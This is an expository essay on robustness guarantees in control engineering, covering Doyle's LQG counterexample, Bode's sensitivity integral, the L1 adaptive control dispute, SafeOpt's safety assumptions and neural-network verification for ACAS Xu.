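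Engineers hoped that the LQG regulator would keep the stability margins of the LQR. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG regulators have no guaranteed margins.

The proof is a two-state example. The plant is 1/(s − 1)², and the sensor measures only one of its states. Doyle chose the cost and the noise so that both regulator gains equal f and both estimator gains equal d:

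f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ),

where q is the weight on errors and σ is the strength of the disturbances. Now suppose that the real actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes. The loop can be stable only if both of these expressions are positive:

1 + (1 − m)·d·f

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)·d·f

When q and σ are both 60, f and d are both 10. The first condition then requires m to be below 1.01, and the second requires it to be above 0.92. The full stability test for this loop raises the lower limit to 0.93. If time is measured in seconds, an actuator 2% stronger than the model assumes (m = 1.02) makes errors double about every 16 seconds.

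The table compares this design with an LQR that has the same gains but measures both states.

| Design | Actuator strength tolerated | Phase error tolerated | Added delay tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 20% of the modeled strength or more | 78° either way | 0.14 seconds |
| LQG | 93% to 101% | 23° of lag, 0.9° of lead | 0.30 seconds |

The LQG design tolerates twice as much added delay as the LQR, but a 1% error can destabilize it. A manufacturer could truthfully quote only the delay figure, so a reviewer should ask about several kinds of error.

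Retuning does not help much. Both f and d are always at least 4, so the design can tolerate an actuator at most 6.25% too strong, whatever the values of q and σ. Increasing q and σ shrinks this margin, although many engineers at the time thought it made a design less sensitive. Lee and colleagues constructed a similarly fragile example with a stable plant, so the fragility does not depend on the plant being unstable.

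### How the margin disappeared

The regulator's margins apply when it computes commands from the true state. The estimator's errors provably decay to zero when the model is exact. If the actuator's strength is m times what the model assumes, the equation for the estimation error gains an extra term, (m − 1)·u, where u is the command.

When m is 1, this term is zero and the commands have no effect on the estimation error. For any other m, each command adds to the estimation error, which then changes the next command, creating a feedback loop that neither part has by itself. The loop's strength grows with (m − 1)·d·f, which equals 1 at the upper stability limit.

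The mistake was to assume that the LQG regulator had a property that researchers had proved only for the LQR. Developers can make the same mistake when they prove something about a planner that is given the true state of its surroundings and then deploy it with a learned perception system. Even if the perception system is accurate on average, its errors can depend on what the planner does, and the original proof does not cover that dependence.

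### Buying the margin back

Doyle suggested designing the filter as though extra noise entered the plant, so that each measurement corrects the filter's predictions more strongly. This idea became loop transfer recovery, which adds the fictitious noise at the actuator. According to *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025), the technique matured quickly, even for plants with several inputs and outputs.

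Applied to the example above, it gives the following results. The last column is the average cost under the noise that is really there.

| Strength of fictitious noise | Actuator strength tolerated | Cost relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% to 101% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 74% to 109% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 41% to 155% | 9.9 |

H-infinity design, which George Zames introduced to control engineering in 1981, builds in margins more directly. The designer minimizes the largest amplification at any frequency, rather than an average cost, and can include a stated amount of model error in the problem. Such a controller usually does worse than the LQG regulator when the model is exact. Similarly, certified image classifiers tend to lose accuracy on ordinary inputs.

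These methods show that optimal control is not inherently fragile, but some plants are fragile under any controller. Lee and colleagues mention plants with unstable zeros, which the 1980 adaptive control proofs excluded.

### Why instability raises the price

Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, found a limit that applies to every linear controller. Feedback scales a disturbance at each frequency by S = 1/(1 + L), called the sensitivity. The controller suppresses disturbances where |S| is below 1 and amplifies them where |S| is above 1. The peak of |S| also measures the margin, because 1/|S| is the distance between L and −1.

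Bode's integral adds up the logarithm of |S| over all frequencies. If L falls off quickly enough at high frequencies, the total is

∫ ln|S| dω = π × (the sum of the growth rates of the loop's unstable modes).

If the plant and controller are stable, the total is zero, so suppression at some frequencies requires equal amplification at others, on a logarithmic scale. Instability makes the total positive, so amplification must outweigh suppression. The plant in Doyle's example has two unstable modes, each with a growth rate of 1, which gives a total of 2π. The LQG design puts some of this amplification at the lowest frequencies, where it makes a constant disturbance in the output 101 times larger.

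*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) compares control design to digging a ditch, where the dirt from every hole has to go somewhere. Stein says that no real machine follows its model at very high frequencies, so the designer can't make the dirt harmless by spreading it thinly over them. The designer can shape the loop only up to some limit, which Stein calls the available bandwidth.

Stein's main case is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that first flew in 1984. At its worst, any pitch error grew at a rate of 6 per second, doubling every 0.12 seconds. Stein put the available bandwidth at 40 radians per second and wanted good control up to 3. Suppose |S| rises in proportion to frequency up to 3 radians per second, stays at its peak M up to 40, and equals 1 beyond that. Bode's integral then gives

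ln M = (6π + 3)/40 = 0.55,

so the peak is about 1.7. The same hardware on a stable aircraft would allow a peak of 1.08. The best phase margin in Stein's worked design was 35 degrees, while the military standard required 45. Several design teams had searched for a controller that met the standard, and argued about one another's mistakes, before the program received an exemption. Stein's calculation would have shown them the difficulty in advance.

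The integral is a theorem, but the figure of 40 radians per second is a judgment. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) checked that figure against detailed NASA models and found it about right, but found Stein's reasons for it wrong. Stein had attributed the limit to the bending of the fuselage and the computer's sampling rate, whereas in the models it came from the actuators and their interaction with the control law. The control law had raised the available bandwidth from about 25 to 40 radians per second, so the limit was not purely a property of the hardware.

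The margins in the models are also smaller than Stein estimated. In one flight condition, where pitch errors grow at a rate of 5.1 per second, the peak of S is 2.7. Grauer concludes that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design. Estimates for the newer X-59 based on its hardware alone were too optimistic, which supports that view. The calculation is therefore good for recognizing a difficult problem early, but engineers still need detailed models to find the actual margin.

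Even an accurate margin of this kind applies only to small movements. Stein simulated an X-29 controller with a limit on how fast the control surfaces could move. The controller handled small commands normally, but a command slightly above a certain size made the aircraft diverge. Press reports attributed the 1989 crash of a Gripen fighter prototype to a similar limit.

### Learned controllers can have the same weakness

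A controller that learns by trial and error, without an explicit model, can still have this problem. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this kind of learning on a sampled version of Doyle's plant. Their program started from 30,000 random controllers, improved each in small steps and kept the best. That controller's cost was 8.3% above the optimum, and it was stable only for actuator strengths between 96.3% and 101.1% of the training value. More data would not have helped, since the program calculated each controller's cost exactly.

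They also trained controllers for a simplified flexible aircraft. The best ones all scored between 0.0075 and 0.0085 in training (lower is better), but the gain increase they were guaranteed to tolerate ranged from 1.3% to 31%. You can therefore tell very little about a controller's margin from a good training score.

Adding more random disturbance during training is not a reliable remedy, because an outside disturbance differs from an error inside the loop. In Doyle's example, adding disturbance makes the margin smaller. Venkataraman and Seiler had more success by randomly varying the actuator's strength by up to 40% during training. Larger variations increased both the margins and the cost.

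Fragile problems also take more data to learn. Lee and colleagues proved a lower limit on the extra cost of any controller learned from recorded data, which applies once there is enough data. In their version of the example, σ is both the weight on commands and the strength of the sensor noise, and the limit is proportional to 1/(N·σ^1.5) for N recorded runs. If σ is 100 times smaller, keeping the limit the same takes 1,000 times as much data, even though the sensor is less noisy.

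### Ask for the smallest error that breaks the property

Doyle and Stein argued in 1981 that no model is complete without an assessment of its errors. They also gave an exact test of whether a design tolerates those errors. Let T = L/(1 + L). If engineers know only the error's maximum relative size at each frequency, the loop is certain to stay stable if and only if that size is below 1/|T| everywhere. This assumes that the error does not change the number of unstable modes.

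For the LQG design above, 1/|T| is 1% for constant signals, 29% at 1 radian per second and about 800% at 10. Models are usually most accurate for slow signals, but few are accurate to 1%. An electric heater, for example, delivers 1% more power when its supply voltage rises by half a percent, and mains voltage commonly varies by more than that.

A reviewer should ask for the smallest error that breaks the promised property, in units an engineer can measure on the machine. In the X-29 flight condition with the peak of 2.7, the phase margin is 35 degrees at 14.3 radians per second, or 43 milliseconds of added delay. An engineer can compare that delay with the measured delays of the sensors, computer and actuators. The comparison is hard to make from the margin in degrees alone, and the term "provably stable" gives no figure to compare.

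The measure of tolerable error should also cover errors that occur together. Grauer notes that a loop can have good gain and phase margins separately and still fail when small errors in both coincide. The peak of the sensitivity function S is a better guide because it bounds both margins at once. If the system keeps learning, the margin must hold for every setting the learner can reach, because parameter drift can use up a margin that was initially ample.

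## Compare the claim with the proof and with a simpler design

A theorem with testable assumptions and a good margin can still prove less than its authors claim, and it may also hold for a simpler design that does no learning. Engineers raised both complaints against L1 adaptive control, which Naira Hovakimyan, Chengyu Cao and others developed in the 2000s so that adaptive controllers could learn quickly without becoming fragile. The dispute divided Narendra and Valavani, who had co-written one of the 1980 stability proofs. Narendra later co-signed a critique of L1 control, while Valavani helped test it in flight.

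### How the controller works

Take again the plant dx/dt = a·x + u, with command u and an unknown constant a. If a is positive, x grows by itself. The reference model is now dm/dt = −3m + 3r, which approaches the requested value r at a rate of 3 per second. With θ standing for a + 3, the plant is

dx/dt = −3x + u + θ·x,

and the command 3r − θ·x would make it match the model exactly, if the designer knew θ.

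Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a controller with three parts. A state predictor simulates the plant, using an estimate q in place of θ:

dp/dt = −3p + u + q·x.

An update law changes the estimate at the rate −Γ·x·z, where z = p − x is the prediction error and Γ is the speed of learning, which the designer sets very high. Finally, a low-pass filter smooths the command. Instead of applying 3r − q·x directly, the controller moves u toward it:

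du/dt = 10·(3r − q·x − u).

The number 10 is the filter's bandwidth in radians per second. The filter passes changes much slower than this and greatly weakens much faster ones.

The predictor receives the same command as the plant, so u cancels out of the prediction error, which obeys dz/dt = −3z + (q − θ)·x. The Lyapunov function V = z² + (q − θ)²/Γ changes at the rate −6z², whatever command the controller sends. If the predictor starts from the plant's true state, z therefore never exceeds the initial error in q divided by √Γ. The proof still holds if the designer adds a filter, and faster learning makes the prediction more accurate.

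However, an accurate prediction does not make the plant stable. Hovakimyan and colleagues point out that p and x could both grow without limit while staying close together, and ruling this out requires a further condition.

### What the theorem proves

Hovakimyan's group says in the University of Illinois' online *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* that the theory "decouples estimation (adaptation) from control (robustness)" and provides performance bounds that engineers can predict. Hovakimyan (2012), in *L1 Adaptive Control and its Transition to Aerospace Applications*, put the first claim more strongly: "Robustness is not affected by adaptation rates." These claims addressed a practical problem. Certifiers of commercial aircraft rely on gain and phase margins computed at every operating point, and conventional adaptive controllers had no comparable figures.

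The theorem compares the real controller with a hypothetical reference controller that has the same filter but uses the true value of θ. Even the reference controller cannot cancel θ·x completely, because the filter delays its response. The uncancelled part changes x, which creates a new uncancelled part, and so on. The theorem requires these repeated effects to shrink.

The L1 norm, which gives the method its name, measures the largest factor by which a linear system can magnify the peak of a signal. It equals the area under the absolute value of the system's response to a brief pulse. For the uncancelled part in this example, the pulse response is (10e^(−10t) − 3e^(−3t))/7, and the area is 0.119. The norm condition is then

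0.119 × |θ| < 1,

so |θ| must be below 8.4, and a must lie between about −11.4 and 5.4.

When the condition holds, the theorem gives two bounds. For a plant with a = 5 that starts from rest, the reference controller keeps x within 22 times the largest command. The true worst case is 1.5 times, so this bound is valid but far too loose to help an engineer. The second bound limits the gap between the real controller and the reference controller. If the designer knows only that |θ| is at most 8, the gap for the same plant is at most 0.44 when Γ is 10,000 and 0.044 when Γ is a million.

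These bounds can fairly be called "predictable in advance", because an engineer can compute them before switching the machine on, but they require the predictor to start at the plant's true state. Romeo Ortega and Elena Panteley, two of the method's main critics, object that sensor errors always violate this requirement. They are right, but the problem is less serious than it sounds. If the predictor starts 0.1 away from the plant, the limit on the prediction error at Γ = 10,000 rises only from 0.16 to 0.19, although faster learning can then never bring it below 0.1. Hovakimyan and colleagues also give bounds for this case.

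### The PI controller inside

A proportional-integral (PI) controller adds two terms, one proportional to the present error and the other to its running total. It is the standard controller in industry, and it learns nothing about the system it controls. *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1–"Adaptive" Control* (Ortega and Panteley, 2014) showed that the L1 controller is a PI controller with a temporary disturbance added.

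1. Separate the true θ from the error in its estimate. The filter equation becomes du/dt = 10·(3r − θ·x − u) − 10·(q − θ)·x.
2. Rearrange the plant equation to get u + θ·x = dx/dt + 3x.
3. Substitute this into the filter equation. The unknown θ disappears from the main part, leaving du/dt = 30·(r − x) − 10·dx/dt − 10·(q − θ)·x.
4. Add up both sides over time. Apart from a constant set by the starting state, u is 30 times the running total of r − x, minus 10x, minus 10 times the running total of (q − θ)·x.

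The first two terms form a PI controller with gains of 30 and 10. Anyone can build it without knowing *a*, since its gains depend only on the filter and the reference model. Only the last term depends on the learning.

That contribution fades if all the signals stay bounded. V cannot fall below zero, so the prediction error z must go to zero. The equation for z shows that it can stay at zero only if (q − θ)·x also goes to zero. Ortega and Panteley proved this for plants of any order when the controller measures the whole state. The substitution in the first three steps works for any update law, including one that chooses q at random.

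The L1 controller therefore cannot stabilize a plant that the PI controller fails to stabilize. Ortega and Panteley's *L1–"Adaptive" Control Always Converges to a Linear PI Control* gives a short proof. If the L1 controller kept every signal bounded from every starting point, its learning term would fade and leave only the PI loop, so the PI loop could not have growing solutions either.

In the example, the stability of the PI loop depends on the roots of s² + (10 − a)·s + 30, so the loop is stable whenever a is below 10.

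| a | 0.119 × abs(a + 3), which must be below 1 | PI loop | Added delay the PI loop tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 2.03 | Stable | 1.2 seconds |
| −3 | 0 | Stable | 157 ms |
| 5 | 0.96 | Stable | 82 ms |
| 9 | 1.43 | Stable | 28 ms |
| 12 | 1.79 | Unstable | None |

With this filter, the L1 theorem does not cover a plant with a = 12. The L1 controller does fail on that plant, but the failure does not contradict anything Hovakimyan and colleagues proved. They would tell the designer to choose a wider filter. A bandwidth of 22 satisfies the norm condition, while the PI controller needs a bandwidth only just above 12 to be stable.

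A wider filter reduces the delay the system can tolerate. For a plant with a = −3, raising the bandwidth from 10 to 22 lowers that delay from 157 to 71 milliseconds. Hovakimyan and colleagues acknowledge that robustness limits the bandwidth.

The norm condition can be verified for the plant above in a few lines of arithmetic, so the abstract of Ortega and Panteley's *Comments on L1-adaptive control* (2014) overstates the critics' case when it calls the condition impossible to verify even in basic examples. Elsewhere they give a defensible version of the claim, that no single filter satisfies the condition for every scalar plant and reference model.

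The condition is also stricter than stability requires. It excludes the plant with a = −20, which is stable without a controller. In this scalar example, the L1 loop stays bounded for every constant a below 10, because the gap between the real and reference controllers stays bounded whenever the PI loop is stable.

### Remove the learning and repeat the proof

The norm condition has one advantage over the simple test on the roots. It still works when *a* changes over time, as it would on an aircraft that changes speed. Such changes might seem to justify using learning.

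However, the substitution also works when *a* changes. The reference controller, which supposedly knows θ, sends exactly the same commands as the PI controller, which doesn't know θ. The first bound in the theorem is therefore a guarantee about a PI controller. It holds however fast *a* changes within the permitted range, and it needs no predictor. The second bound limits how far the learning can make the plant deviate from its behavior under the PI controller. To prove the second bound when *a* changes, Hovakimyan and colleagues also have to assume a limit on how fast *a* changes.

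In this example, deleting the learning makes the guarantee stronger because it removes two assumptions and an error term. Raising Γ improves the bound because it makes the learning term matter less.

A special case allows an exact check of the advertised decoupling. If the designer knows that a = −3 and the controller must learn only a constant disturbance at the plant's input, the whole loop is linear and the ordinary margins apply. *Comparison of architectures and robustness of model reference adaptive controllers* (2014) analyzes this case and suggests that "adaptive" may be the wrong word for such controllers. The table applies the loop formulas of Hovakimyan and colleagues to a reference model with a rate of 3 and a filter with a bandwidth of 10. Actuator strength is relative to the designer's assumption.

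| Speed of learning Γ | Strength tolerated, no filter | Delay tolerated, no filter | Strength tolerated, with filter | Delay tolerated, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Any increase | 341 ms | 5.2 times | 402 ms |
| 100 | Any increase | 30 ms | 1.7 times | 68 ms |
| 1,000 | Any increase | 3 ms | 1.34 times | 131 ms |
| 10,000 | Any increase | 0.3 ms | 1.30 times | 155 ms |

The filter solves the problem its designers cared about most, which is that fast adaptation otherwise leaves almost no tolerance for delay. With the filter, the tolerance is about as large as the bandwidth allows. But robustness to errors in the assumed actuator strength does depend on the adaptation rate. As adaptation speeds up, the largest actuator strength the system tolerates falls from 5.2 times the assumed value to 1.3 times.

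Hovakimyan and colleagues make a more careful claim elsewhere in their article, that the margins stay "bounded away from zero" however fast the learning, and the formulas show this. In their example, where the reference model has a rate of 1, the gain margin settles at a factor of 2. They observe that the limiting controller, which L1 control approaches as learning becomes infinitely fast, has an infinite gain margin.

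For the plant in the table, that limiting controller is the PI controller. It tolerates any increase in actuator strength and 157 milliseconds of delay, so it beats the fastest learner on both counts. (Hovakimyan and colleagues also describe a version that estimates the actuator's strength, to which this linear calculation does not apply.)

Learning can help a controller match the reference model more closely than a PI controller does when the requested value varies, but the L1 controller's filter removes this advantage. When the plant has a = 5 and the requested value varies as sin 3t, the reference model responds with a wave of height 0.71, which an unfiltered adaptive controller would eventually match under ideal conditions. The L1 controller settles to a wave of height 1.16, the same as the PI controller, even after its estimate of θ has become exact. *What is L1 adaptive control* (2013)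 makes the general point that the filter removes the guarantee that the tracking error goes to zero. For a constant request, both the L1 and PI controllers reach the right value.

### How the two sides replied

In *L1-Adaptive Control* (2014), Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues compared the method with the standard adaptive design for a simple plant whose state the controller measures. They concluded that the filter worsens both performance and the bounds on robust stability. They also argued that high learning speeds reduce robustness to unmodeled dynamics and make the update law hard to compute accurately. In the first example above, a computer using Euler's method, the simplest way to step an equation forward in time, needs more than 3,300 steps per second when Γ is 10,000 and x is near 1. With fewer steps, the estimate's oscillations keep growing unless something else limits them.

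In an online statement, Hovakimyan's group at the University of Illinois called the paper's theoretical claims about L1 control "plainly wrong" and urged readers to consult its rebuttal. The group made the same complaint about Ortega and Panteley's comments.

The table of margins gives each side some support. At every learning speed shown, the filter increases the tolerated delay but reduces the tolerated actuator strength. Saying that the filter harms robustness in general therefore ignores delay, while the advertised decoupling ignores gain. The critics have a stronger point about the choice of comparison. *What is L1 adaptive control* objects that advocates often compare their method with a standard adaptive controller learning at speeds that robust adaptive control forbids. In the table, an unfiltered controller with Γ = 10 tolerates 341 milliseconds of delay, more than twice as much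 as the filtered controller with Γ = 10,000.

Both sides agree on the central algebra. In a sidebar of their 2011 article, Hovakimyan and colleagues derive a form of the reference controller that "does not depend on the unknown plant parameters and the disturbance". For the scalar plant, this form is exactly Ortega and Panteley's PI controller. Kharisov, Kim and colleagues, including Hovakimyan, went further in the abstract of *Limiting behavior of L1–Adaptive controllers* (2011). As quoted by Ortega and Panteley, they wrote that L1 controllers "approximate an implementable non-adaptive linear controller".

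*Filter Design for L1 Adaptive Output–Feedback Controller* (Kim, Kharisov and Hovakimyan) likewise treats the reference controller as equivalent to a disturbance observer. A disturbance observer is an established fixed design that estimates a disturbance by comparing the plant's behavior with a model, then subtracts the estimate from the command.

The two sides disagree about what the equivalence means. Ortega and Panteley conclude that adaptation is irrelevant to the method and even harmful. They also complain that the method's supporters never explain "decoupling" mathematically. This is a little unfair, because the margin calculation does explain it for the linear case. Hovakimyan accepts that the L1 and limiting controllers behave equivalently when learning is fast, but argues that the L1 design is easier to build and extend. The fixed controller has to invert the reference model, whereas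 the fast predictor approximates that inverse automatically. Engineers can also modify the predictor without changing the control law.

That defense is weak for the plants in Ortega and Panteley's theorem. The inverse of the reference model in the example contains dx/dt, but the running total in step 4 turns this into x, which the controller already measures. The defense is more persuasive for nonlinear reference models, where the linear formula for the limiting controller no longer applies.

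The Q&A page also compares L1 control with an ordinary PI controller. It describes an L1 controller for a known plant with an unknown disturbance as a PI controller that uses a prediction error instead of the usual error and filters the command. Designers can then set the integral gain as high as the computer permits, which the page calls the main benefit because it lets the controller respond to rapid changes. But the PI controller derived above already has the response that L1 control approaches as its adaptation becomes infinitely fast, so the comparison favors L1 control only against a PI controller with different gains.

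Pettersson, Åström and colleagues (2012) reached a more moderate conclusion in *Analysis of Linear L1 Adaptive Control Architectures for Aerospace Applications*. They worked at the aircraft maker Saab and Lund University, and wanted to know whether adaptive control could improve Saab's products. They analyzed a common form of L1 control that recalculates its estimate at regular intervals. They found that it is an ordinary linear controller while its estimates stay within their preset limits, as they normally do.

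Pettersson and colleagues then compared the L1 design with conventional state feedback plus integral action on a model of a fighter jet. The L1 design rejected disturbances at the plant's input much better, but it also passed more sensor noise to the control surfaces. Doubling the filter's bandwidth strengthened both effects. They note that many other methods could produce the same controller, but they value L1 control as a structured way to find it. This assessment is useful because it separates how good the design is from the explanation of why it works, so an engineer can adopt the gains that L1 theory recommends without accepting that learning makes them work.

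The argument continued in 2015, when Ortega, Panteley and Bobtsov's *Comments on 'comparison of architectures and robustness of model reference adaptive controllers'* called the claim that adding a filter creates a new architecture "specious".

### What the flight tests show

L1 control has performed well in flight tests. NASA flew it on AirSTAR, a remotely piloted jet built as a 5.5% scale model of an airliner. According to Hovakimyan, when the stick moved the control surfaces directly, the pilot failed in all three attempts to hold the aircraft at an 18-degree angle of attack, which is beyond the stall. With the L1 controller, the pilot succeeded repeatedly. NASA described the 2010 tests as the first successful flights by an "all-adaptive control law" that dealt with both reduced stability and actuator failures.

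The phrase "all-adaptive" needs the same care as "decoupled". The University of Illinois' *AirSTAR* page explains that the system also contained a fixed stability augmentation system for pitch and roll. The adaptive part handled the pilot's commands, and its settings stayed the same throughout the flight envelope. However, engineers varied the reference model between flight regimes.

Direct stick control is also a weak baseline. In *A Piloted Evaluation of Damage Accommodating Flight Control*, Cunningham, Cox and colleagues compare nine control laws flown on the same aircraft during the 2010 campaign. A pilot had to line up with a simulated runway from an offset position, first with the aircraft intact and then with each of two simulated failures. The less severe failure left the aircraft with roughly neutral stability, and the other made it unstable. The pilot rated each attempt from 1 (excellent)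 to 10 (uncontrollable). In a separate test, engineers added delay until the aircraft was close to uncontrollable. The table shows seven of the nine control laws.

| Control law | Intact | Neutral | Unstable | Added delay at loss of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 105 ms |
| Composite adaptive | 4 | 4 | 7 | 65 ms |
| LQR with PI action (fixed) | 4 | 7 | 9 | 70 ms |
| Derivative-free adaptive | 4 | 6 | 9 | 105 ms |
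| LQR (fixed) | 4 | 7 | 9 | 200 ms |
| H-infinity (fixed) | 3 | 5 | 10 | 185 ms |
| Direct stick | 4 and 5 (two attempts) | 10 | Not flown | Not listed |

L1 control did well here, and the other adaptive designs generally coped with the failures better than the fixed ones. The H-infinity controller matched L1 until the most severe failure, when the pilot lost control of the aircraft. Cunningham and colleagues treat the results as an initial screening. They had only one pilot, mostly did not repeat runs, and flew in varying weather. Turbulence was light on the L1 flight and moderate on the flight with LQR and PI action. The pilot thought wind and turbulence had worsened some ratings by a point.

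Two teams each supplied both an adaptive and a fixed design, which makes their results more informative about learning. In one pair, the composite adaptive law scored 4 and 7 in the two failures, while LQR with PI action scored 7 and 9, but the adaptive law flew in calmer air. The other pair was tested on the same very smooth flight. Its adaptive law scored one point better than the fixed design with neutral stability and no better when the aircraft was unstable, and it tolerated about half as much delay as the fixed design. These results are some evidence that adaptation can help a damaged aircraft, but neither pair included L1 control.

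LQR with PI action did worse than L1 in the table, but this does not refute the PI explanation, because that controller had different gains. A fair test would compare L1 with the fixed controller that L1 theory yields, using the same filter, on the same day, and with a pilot who did not know which was active. None of the nine control laws was described as this fixed controller. Until someone runs such a test, the flights show that the L1 design produces good controllers, but do not show whether its learning contributed. Ortega and Panteley say that the successes are unsurprising, because PI controllers are known to be robust and the reported applications suit them.

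Another series of flights used Rohrs's example. In *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues (2010) added an adaptive controller to a small drone with a commercial autopilot to improve its turning. Their software inserted artificial unmodeled dynamics between the drone's measured turn rate and the controller. One version added lag, and another imitated a flexible airframe. A third experiment locked the left aileron in place.

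They first confirmed that a conventional adaptive controller went unstable in this setup, as Rohrs's had, and that some standard repairs restored stability. The L1 controller then stayed stable and predictable. This is good evidence that it avoids the parameter drift Rohrs found, and the team deserves credit for choosing a test designed to break adaptive controllers.

A fixed controller has no parameters to drift, and one with the ideal gain would have easily passed Rohrs's original test. Passing that test therefore shows only that a learning controller has avoided a weakness of learning. To show an advantage, the learning controller would have to succeed where a well-tuned fixed controller fails.

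### Apply the comparisons to a learned policy

The same two questions apply to any guarantee for a learning system. Does the theorem prove the advertised property? Does the learning part add anything to the guarantee?

A reviewer can answer the first question by writing the advertised sentence next to the theorem's conclusion and looking for words with no counterpart. The L1 theorem has no counterpart for "decoupled", and its nearest equivalent is a margin that stays above some fixed value. The theorem does cover "predictable", but the reviewer should still compute the bound, which in the example was 15 times larger than the true worst case.

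To test whether the guarantee depends on learning, the reviewer should replace the learned quantity with a constant, or with its true value, and repeat the proof. If the conclusion still holds, the guarantee comes from the rest of the design. The comparison is fair only if the simpler design gets the same measurements, command limits and amount of tuning. Learning may still improve average performance, but the developers should support that claim with experiments rather than the theorem.

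Researchers now combine L1 control with learned policies. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) starts with a learned motion policy and adds an L1 term to the nominal command to cancel disturbances and modeling errors. The paper calls the filter the key to decoupling adaptation from robustness. It credits a 2010 book by Hovakimyan and Cao for guarantees on the system's behavior while it settles and for robustness margins that engineers can compute in advance.

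Guarantees of this kind limit how far a machine strays from its intended motion, but they do not show that the policy learned a safe motion. If the policy plans a path through a glass of water, and the bound keeps the robot's hand within one centimeter of that path, the L1 term helps the hand follow the path into the glass.

The learned policy and the L1 term also need separate baselines. For the policy, a reviewer could substitute a hand-written path and check whether the bound changes. The L1 term in this architecture updates its estimate at regular intervals, like the controllers that Pettersson and colleagues found to be linear in normal operation. Its natural baseline is therefore a disturbance observer with the same filter on the same robot.

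## Check that the deployed system is the one in the theorem

Engineers made practical adaptive controllers safer by adding protections that the 1980 stability proofs did not cover. Other differences between a system and its theorem make the system more dangerous, and the theorem can still be correct. A programmer may replace a constant in the proof with a guess. Engineers may prove a property of one component but deploy a larger system. The formal statement that a computer checked may also differ from the claim in the announcement.

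### Constants replaced by guesses

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tunes a machine by trial and error while avoiding dangerous settings. Suppose a robot arm has one adjustable gain, and each gain has a score that must stay above 0. The engineer knows one gain that meets this requirement. SafeOpt measures that gain's score, calculates which nearby gains must also score above 0, and tries one of them. It repeats these steps, and the range of gains it classifies as safe grows.

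For each gain, the calculation predicts a score μ and places a confidence band around it, extending β·σ above and below. Here σ is the uncertainty of the prediction, which grows with distance from the gains already tried, and β is a multiplier. SafeOpt tries a gain only if the bottom of the band, μ − β·σ, is above 0. The method is therefore safe only if β is large enough to keep the true score inside the band.

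*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that an extended version tries only safe settings, with a probability that the engineer chooses in advance. The theorem assumes that large measurement errors are at least as rare as in a bell curve, and that the unknown function has a norm of at most B. The norm measures how tall and how steep a function is. For the common choice used below, a function with norm B never rises above B or has a slope steeper than B. The theorem holds for any function within that limit, even one picked by an adversary.

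A standard formula for the multiplier is

β = B + R·√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where R is the size of the noise, γ measures how much the trials have revealed, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With R = 0.1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.01, the second term is only 0.46, so nearly all of β comes from B.

Nobody knows B for a real machine, and programmers often set β to a constant such as 2. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler et al., 2024) points out that this shortcut invalidates all the theoretical safety guarantees.

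A small example shows how much can go wrong. Suppose the known gain scores exactly 1, with no noise, and the scores of two gains a distance d apart have a correlation of exp(−d²/2). At a distance d from the known gain, the predicted score is then exp(−d²/2), and σ is √(1 − exp(−d²)). Suppose also that the true function has a norm of 10.

| Multiplier β | Gains declared safe | Lowest score possible among them |
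|---|---|---|
| 2 | Within 0.47 of the known gain | −3.6 |
| 5 | Within 0.20 | −1.0 |
| 10 | Within 0.10 | 0.0 |

With β = 2, SafeOpt classifies a gain 0.4 away as safe, although a function with a norm of only 2.6 could be below 0 there.

Fiedler and colleagues showed that such failures also happen in practice. They found that true functions left the heuristic band, then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, each time from a random safe start. They considered this test relatively benign, but SafeOpt still tried unsafe settings in some runs. The experiment is better evidence than the worst-case table above that ordinary functions cause trouble, because the table assumes an adversary chooses the function.

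The first remedy, Real-β-SafeOpt, calculates β from a proper formula at every step. The theorem then applies again, but it still requires the norm bound B. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type methods are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on a numerical bound on the norm.

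Measurements alone cannot supply that bound. In the example, the smallest norm that fits the one measurement is 1, but functions with norms of 10 or 1,000 fit it equally well. More data can raise the smallest possible norm but never sets a largest one. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm as the trials proceed, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves a safety theorem for an algorithm that deliberately overestimates it. Any such theorem still needs another assumption in place of B, and a reviewer should find out what it is.

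Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative, LoSBO, which bases safety on two simpler numbers, the steepest possible slope L and the largest possible measurement error E. After measuring a score y at one setting, it treats only the settings within (y − E)/L of that one as safe. With a score of 1, an error of at most 0.1 and a slope of at most 10, that distance is 0.09. The algorithm still uses the confidence band to choose which safe setting to try next, so a bad band can waste trials but no longer affects safety.

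This is an improvement because an engineer can often say how fast a score could change, in units that are meaningful for the machine. But it is still an assumption, and if the slope can really reach 12, a gain 0.09 away could score −0.18. LoSBO also needs a hard limit on the noise, whereas SafeOpt's theorem allows rare large errors.

### A proved component in an unproved loop

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Every second it either reports that there is no conflict or commands a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An early prototype looked up these commands in a table too large for most aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. There is one network for each combination of five possible previous commands and nine values for the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

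In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that could prove statements about such networks for every input in a range. It proved, for example, that certain networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching within a stated range of distances and speeds. The networks passed many of Reluplex's checks, but not all.

Each check covered one network's output at one moment, and none showed that an aircraft following the commands would avoid a collision. Similarly, the thermostat with a gain of 5 provably always cools when its sensor reads warm, yet its loop is unstable.

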